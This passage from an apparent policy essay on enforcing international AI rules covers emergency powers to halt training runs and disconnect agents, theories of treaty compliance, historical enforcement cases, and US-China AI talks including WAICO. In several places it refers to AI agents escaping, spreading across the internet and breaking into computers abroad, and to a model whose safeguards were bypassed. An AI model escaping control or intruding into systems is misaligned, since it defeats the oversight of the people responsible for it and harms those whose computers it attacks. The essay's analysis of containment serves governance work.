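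The best reason to go slowly is the risk of blaming the wrong party. On 16 July, Hugging Face could not tell whether the attackers had used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one that anybody could download. A government in a hurry to punish might have accused a hostile state or the wrong developer. Even experts with good access make mistakes at first. METR's team initially thought a recurring label in the agents' messages was a project phase, and learned only on its third visit that it was an agent's name. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation of such an incident to take weeks or months, although narrower inquiries could establish basic facts sooner.

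### Which remedies need to be fast

The agency needs to be able to halt chips, disconnect agents from the internet and secure saved models within hours, because these measures are much less useful once the run has finished or the agents have spread. It should preserve logs just as quickly, before anyone can delete or alter them. Warnings to other companies are urgent too, and they need less proof than a halt because a mistaken warning does less harm.

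Fines, the loss of a licence or vote, and UN sanctions can wait for a proper investigation, because the company or government can still be penalised three months later and the agency can keep its chips switched off in the meantime. Trade restrictions can usually wait as well, except when the accused party is about to receive chips it needs for its next training run. Other governments may then have to hold the shipment before they know whether the accusation is true.

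Once a model's weights have spread, the urgent task is defence, such as fixing the software flaws the model can exploit. Governments can begin that work before they know who released the weights.

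## Which powers states would accept, and whether they would bind the United States and China

An agency can halt a training run within hours only if governments have given it that right. The United States and China, whose consent matters most, would also give up the most by granting it.

### Two meanings of legitimacy

Buchanan and Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. An AI agency might have fair procedures and still fail because governments deny its authority. Ruling, as they define it, includes penalising non-compliance. An agency that can switch off a data centre clearly rules in this sense, so it has more to justify than one that only inspects, which hardly rules at all.

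Signing a treaty may not be enough to justify such powers. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010) describes a common view that international institutions now have more power than the consent of states alone can justify. The paper criticises the standard proposed by Buchanan, a philosopher, and Keohane, a political scientist, but they also ask for more than consent. Their standard considers whether outsiders can hold the institution to account, whether it discloses enough for critics to judge it, and whether it delivers benefits that states could not otherwise get.

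An expert agency would have fairly strong consent from its members, since each would ratify the treaty and could later leave. States consented to the Security Council's powers when they joined the UN, but the Charter has no clause for leaving, and a member cannot opt out of a particular Chapter VII resolution. Buchanan and Keohane require continuing consent only from democracies, because an autocrat may not speak for the people he rules. An AI agency could therefore meet their standard without China, but it would then have no access to Chinese data centres.

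The agency would also be more accountable than the Council. Its members could dismiss the director-general, whereas nobody can vote a permanent member off the Council. Since 2022, the General Assembly has met within ten working days of each veto to debate it, but it cannot override the veto. The two bodies are closer on transparency. The Council votes in public but does most of its bargaining in private. An AI agency would have to keep much of its evidence secret because details of a training run could help a competitor. Outsiders would therefore need to trust a reviewer who had seen the evidence.

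The Security Council has a poor record in weapons cases when its permanent members disagree. An AI agency would be new, so governments would have to give it the power to impose penalties before seeing how well it used that power. They could reduce this risk by starting with temporary stop orders and voting on heavier penalties later, when they knew how often the agency made mistakes.

Governments value the Council's approval even though few consider the Council impartial. The political scientist Erik Voeten argued in 2005 that this approval matters because it reflects a bargain among the great powers. When the Council authorises a measure, other governments learn that no great power objects strongly enough to block it, so taking part is less likely to draw them into a larger conflict. The vote also helps them coordinate on which uses of power to accept and which to resist. After the United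 States invaded Iraq in 2003 without clear authorisation, India refused to send troops, citing the lack of an explicit UN mandate.

A Security Council vote to penalise a small country over AI would show that neither the United States nor China was willing to block the penalty, which an expert agency's decision could not show. But Voeten's argument also implies that the Council would be of little use if either of them were accused.

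Many governments complain that the Security Council does not represent most of the world. Its permanent members have about a quarter of the world's people. Neither India, the most populous country, nor any of Africa's 54 states has a permanent seat, though the African states share three elected ones. Changing the membership requires ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members. Guterres said in July that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). An AI agency could give more countries a say, but a penalty that most of the world supported would still need the cooperation of the few countries that hold the chips.

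### Strong obligations or many members

Agreements that demand more usually attract fewer governments. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, for example, which opened for signature in September 2024, imposes legal obligations, but a report by the research project ENSURED describes trade-offs that negotiators made to reach consensus. States can choose how to apply the convention to private companies, and it does not cover activities that protect national security. Even so, Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, wrote in August that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it.

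Governments can also weaken a strong power after accepting it. The United States accepted challenge inspections when it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. In 1998, Congress passed a law that allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and forbids inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. Governments could place similar conditions on access to model weights and source code under an AI treaty.

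Wide membership still matters because companies can move to countries outside a treaty. Suppose a treaty with weak penalties covers countries with 95% of the world's AI chips and stops 20% of the forbidden runs there, while a strict one covers 60% and stops 80%. If forbidden runs are spread in proportion to the chips, the weak treaty stops 19% of them worldwide and the strict one 48%. But some companies stopped by the strict treaty would move outside it. If more than about 60% did, the weak treaty would prevent more forbidden runs, assuming no companies left its member countries to avoid its milder rules.

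Governments could instead agree on one subject at a time. *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a policy paper based on 714 documents from four international organisations, recommends cooperation in specific fields over a comprehensive agreement on broad principles. Almost every state might agree to warn others about escaped AI agents, while a smaller group might also accept inspections. This would postpone the dispute about penalties until governments had some experience of working together.

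### Whether states comply because of penalties

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the 1990s that penalties matter much less than most people think. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests and mostly intend to keep them. When they fail, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, they lack the money or staff to carry it out, or the changes take time. Sanctions are expensive and governments seldom use them, so the Chayeses recommended clearer rules, technical help, regular reports and persuasion.

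George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that the good record of compliance might mean only that treaties require little. They defined a treaty's depth as how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. A treaty that capped training runs at 10²⁸ operations when no company could afford more than 10²⁷ would have perfect compliance and no effect. A deeper limit raises the gain from cheating in Iklé's inequality, so the penalty has to be larger too.

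China's handling of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas, supports the Chayeses' argument. The Montreal Protocol had banned production of the gas worldwide by 2010, but in 2018 researchers reported that emissions were rising again. Measurements from South Korea and Japan traced about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase to eastern China, where companies had probably used the gas to make cheap insulating foam. China inspected factories and shut down illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen sharply. No international body penalised China. However, the Chinese government had little to gain from the breach, which resulted from its failure to control small companies, and stopping them cost the country very little.

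In a 1994 study, the political scientist Ronald Mitchell found that tanker crews often ignored limits on discharging oil at sea, where others could rarely observe them. Almost all owners complied with a later rule requiring equipment such as separate ballast tanks. Inspectors could easily check for the equipment, ports could detain ships without it, and insurers and certifying firms were reluctant to accept those ships. The equipment rule cost owners far more than the discharge rule, so leniency does not explain the better compliance. The equipment rule worked because violations were visible before a ship left port, just as an unlicensed cluster of chips could be visible before a training run.

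The Chayeses' account probably fits most of the breaches an AI agency would see. Companies will disagree about whether two training runs count as one, and some governments will lack engineers to check a data centre's logs. Help and clarification would resolve many of these cases without a penalty. But a low cap on training would be one of the deepest commitments a leading AI power has made, because the state would give up a commercial and military advantage it already has. The account by Downs and his colleagues fits a deliberate breach by such a state much better. An agency that settles hundreds of small cases by persuasion may therefore still be unprepared for this more important kind of breach.

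### What has restrained powerful states

The United States and China could each veto a Security Council penalty, and either could leave an agency that imposed one. The United States has walked out of a technical agency before. In September 1982, a year after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, the IAEA's General Conference rejected the credentials of the Israeli delegation. The United States, the agency's largest funder, stopped taking part and returned only in 1983, after the agency had confirmed that Israel was still a full member. A penalty against the United States itself might well provoke the same response, since a rebuke to an ally did.

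International judgments alone have had little effect on either country. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully supported rebels in Nicaragua and mined its harbours. The United States then vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016, an arbitration tribunal rejected China's claim to historic rights over most of the South China Sea. China called the ruling void and kept its bases there.

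#### Reciprocity

A powerful state may keep an agreement because it wants its rival to keep it too. In 1983, American satellites photographed a large radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, in breach of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The treaty had no agency and no penalties, but the United States said it would not conclude a new agreement on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union took the radar down. This pressure worked, though slowly. Moscow admitted the breach in October 1989, six years after the radar was photographed, and later demolished it.

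Reciprocity deters a breach less if the breach could leave the rival unable to respond. Suppose the rival's response would make a government lose *c* every year from the following year onwards. If the government discounts future losses at 10% a year, they total 10*c*, so a breach that gains it 4*c* leaves it worse off. Let *p* be the probability that the breach gives the government such a lead that the rival can no longer respond. The expected loss falls to (1 − *p*) × 10*c*, which is less than the gain once *p* is above 60%. A forbidden AI model might give a government that kind of lead, which one illegal radar could not have given the Soviet Union. A government that believes the model would do so has a reason to breach, even if it is wrong.

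#### Loss of shared benefits

The UN Charter contains a penalty that applies even to permanent members. Under Article 19, a country that owes two years' contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly. In 1964, the Soviet Union and France owed that much because they refused to pay for peacekeeping missions they opposed. The other members held almost no formal votes for an entire session so that they would not have to apply the rule, and in 1965 the United States stopped insisting that it be applied.

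The same rule had more effect on the United States, which cared enough about its vote to pay but was powerful enough to change the terms. In late 1999, when the country was close to losing its vote, Congress agreed to pay much of what it owed. Congress also demanded a lower American share of the budget, which the UN granted the next year.

The prospect of losing benefits restrains a government only while it values them. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, even though leaving meant losing its say over the organization's work.

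#### Trade retaliation

The World Trade Organization, which can authorise retaliation, provides the best evidence on whether large states obey rulings against them. The table shows four cases that the United States lost and two that China lost.

| Losing country and measure | What the winners could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States, steel tariffs of 2002 | The EU threatened duties on $2.2 billion of goods | President Bush lifted the tariffs 24 days after the final ruling |
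| United States, origin labels on meat | Canada and Mexico could restrict about $1 billion of trade a year | Congress repealed the rule for beef and pork 11 days after the award |
| United States, cotton subsidies | Brazil could restrict trade and suspend some American patents | The United States paid Brazil $147 million a year, and $300 million in a final settlement |
| United States, ban on foreign online gambling | Antigua and Barbuda could suspend obligations worth $21 million a year | No settlement almost two decades after the award |
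| China, limits on rare-earth exports | The United States, the EU and Japan could have sought retaliation | China ended its quotas about five months after the 2014 ruling |
| China, barriers to foreign card networks | The United States could have sought retaliation | An American network received its first licence eight years after the 2012 ruling |

The size of the winner's market matters. The EU, Canada and Mexico could harm American exporters, who then lobbied their own government to settle. Antigua's market was too small for that. Brazil did better than its size would suggest because suspending patents threatened American drug and software companies. China's two cases show that a country can comply promptly on paper but much more slowly in practice. None of these disputes involved an advantage that either government thought vital to its security, so they are better evidence of how an AI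 agency could enforce small obligations than of how it could enforce a limit on the most powerful models.

Trade retaliation has also restrained the United States and China without a court's involvement. In October 2025, after China tightened controls on rare-earth exports, the two governments agreed to a truce in which each suspended some of its restrictions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes the truce as fragile a year later, when Washington had just introduced new limits on China's access to AI technology and Beijing was threatening countermeasures. Each country can hurt the other badly enough to make it bargain. But because both have used this power in their competition over chips, either would find it hard to use the same threat to enforce a safety rule without appearing to want a commercial advantage.

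#### Domestic courts

American courts can stop the president from breaking an international rule if Congress has made the rule part of American law. In 2006, the Supreme Court halted President George W. Bush's military trials at Guantánamo Bay because they violated American military law and the Geneva Conventions, which that law incorporated. Congress authorised a revised form of the trials within months.

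An order from an international agency would carry less weight in American courts. Also in 2006, a federal appeals court held that American courts could not enforce as law the decisions that parties to the Montreal Protocol had made after the United States joined. It warned that letting an international body make American law would raise a constitutional problem. Congress would therefore have to give the agency's stop orders legal effect in advance, perhaps by requiring the national regulator to carry them out. In China, the courts answer to the Communist Party and are very unlikely to block a training run that its leaders want.

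### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

The United States and China began discussing the dangers of AI in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a first round of talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly because the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

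The Trump administration showed little interest in AI talks with China until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments held their first AI dialogue under Trump shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. After the visit, they announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which differ mainly in the dialogue's name, given as the Super Intelligence Dialogue in the U.S. statement and the AI Dialogue in the Chinese one.

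Paul Triolo, a China analyst, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to warn each other through the channel. An AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would probably trigger a warning. Triolo also expected that the channel would need technical staff and that its survival would depend on how well both sides protected sensitive information. By his account, the channel would require some of the same reporting as a verification agency, but the evidence would come from the government whose company was responsible.

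On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips three days before the meeting.

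The clearest commitment from Shenzhen is that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the two presidents had agreed to this, but no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An agency could not enforce the promise in its present form, because a dispute about whether a human was "involved" would be hard to settle without a definition.

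Trump went further on 20 November and announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. This was a notable change, because his government had told the Security Council in September that it rejected global control of the technology. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

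American companies made more specific promises at home. On 3 December, the White House said that six companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. The promises are voluntary, but the audits could eventually give the United States reliable information to share with China.

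The United States and China have accepted talks, warnings and perhaps common testing methods, but they have not publicly agreed to a limit on training, inspection by the other side or a penalty for breaking a promise. Warnings are a sensible place to start, since neither side loses much by learning that an AI agent has escaped. But a government that reports its own company's mistake gives its rival evidence to use against it.

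### China's proposal for an international body

China has created an international AI organisation of its own. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China was the first to ratify it, and founding membership has since grown to 38, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. The original signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. None belonged to the G7 or the EU, as The Business Times' *Waico* points out.

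WAICO has no enforcement powers. According to Magliveras, its functions under the agreement include matching countries that need AI with those that supply it, helping governments build expertise, coordinating technical standards and encouraging open-source development. It deals only with civilian AI. The agreement gives it a Council of all members and a secretariat, but no inspectors, no procedure for finding a breach and no penalties. A member can leave with one year's notice.

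The organisation's voting rules are more relevant to enforcement, because they give China no veto. If the Council fails to reach consensus, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided two-thirds of all members attend. If all 38 founders ratified, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes would then be enough. China may have accepted this because the organisation has so little power over its members. It would probably want a veto if the Council could order a Chinese company to stop training.

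The organisation would also need to change how it is funded before it could act as a judge, because an agency that might have to penalise an AI developer should not depend on that developer's donations. Magliveras notes that the organisation may accept money from companies if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's aims.

Several members would probably resist trade penalties in particular. Xi has criticised restrictions on the export of advanced chips. At the organisation's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official warned that "unilateral coercive measures" widen the technological gap between countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Many developing countries want access to AI more urgently than they want limits on it, so an AI treaty could offer them benefits such as computing power or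 training for their engineers in return for accepting inspections.

UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, invited the United States to join WAICO before the Shenzhen summit. The article describes WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of AI and chips. If each power builds its own group, each group could adopt common standards for its members but could not inspect the other's most important laboratories.

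### Fewer members and stronger powers

A small group of countries could agree on penalties that a worldwide conference would reject, but the value of such an agreement depends largely on which countries join. The Montreal Protocol needed only eleven ratifications to take effect, but they had to come from countries responsible for at least two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it limited. WAICO's agreement needs only three ratifications, from any countries. An AI treaty could delay its strong obligations until countries with a large enough share of the world's computing capacity had joined.

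An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most of the leading developers. Each could admit the other's inspectors and suspend its own commitments if the other cheated, as in Cold War arms treaties. They could also refuse to supply chips to any country that allowed forbidden training. The other UN members would have no vote on rules the two powers imposed on them, and might see the arrangement as a way to protect a shared monopoly. The arrangement would probably last longer if these countries could gain seats and benefits by joining.

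A group of American allies without China would be easier to form but would have less to threaten China with. The United States already denies China the most advanced chips. According to TechRadar, Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could legally buy, as China tried to build its own supply. A threat to withhold chips is weaker if China already expects to do without them. The group might achieve more by offering better chips for Chinese data centres that admitted inspectors, although Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only older ones.

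Members also have to stop their companies from moving abroad to escape the rules. A licence could cover every large training run a company controls, wherever its computers are. Trump has said he will not let American companies build data centres outside the United States. He presented this as economic policy, but it would also keep more of these companies' chips within reach of American regulators.

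The closest model for dealing with countries that stay out is the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Seven exporting countries formed it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and it now has 48 members, including China and the United States. Its members agree not to sell nuclear equipment to most countries unless the buyer accepts IAEA inspections of all its nuclear activities, even if the buyer has signed no treaty with the group. The makers of advanced chips could likewise require buyers to admit inspectors, keep a register of large runs and obey temporary stop orders.

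The group's guidelines are not legally binding, however, and powerful members have obtained or claimed exceptions. In 2008, the United States persuaded the others to exempt India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not allow inspectors into its military reactors. China has built reactors for Pakistan that other members considered a breach of the guidelines. It argued that an agreement made before it joined the group in 2004 covered the reactors. Chip suppliers would face similar pressure when an important ally wanted chips but refused inspections.
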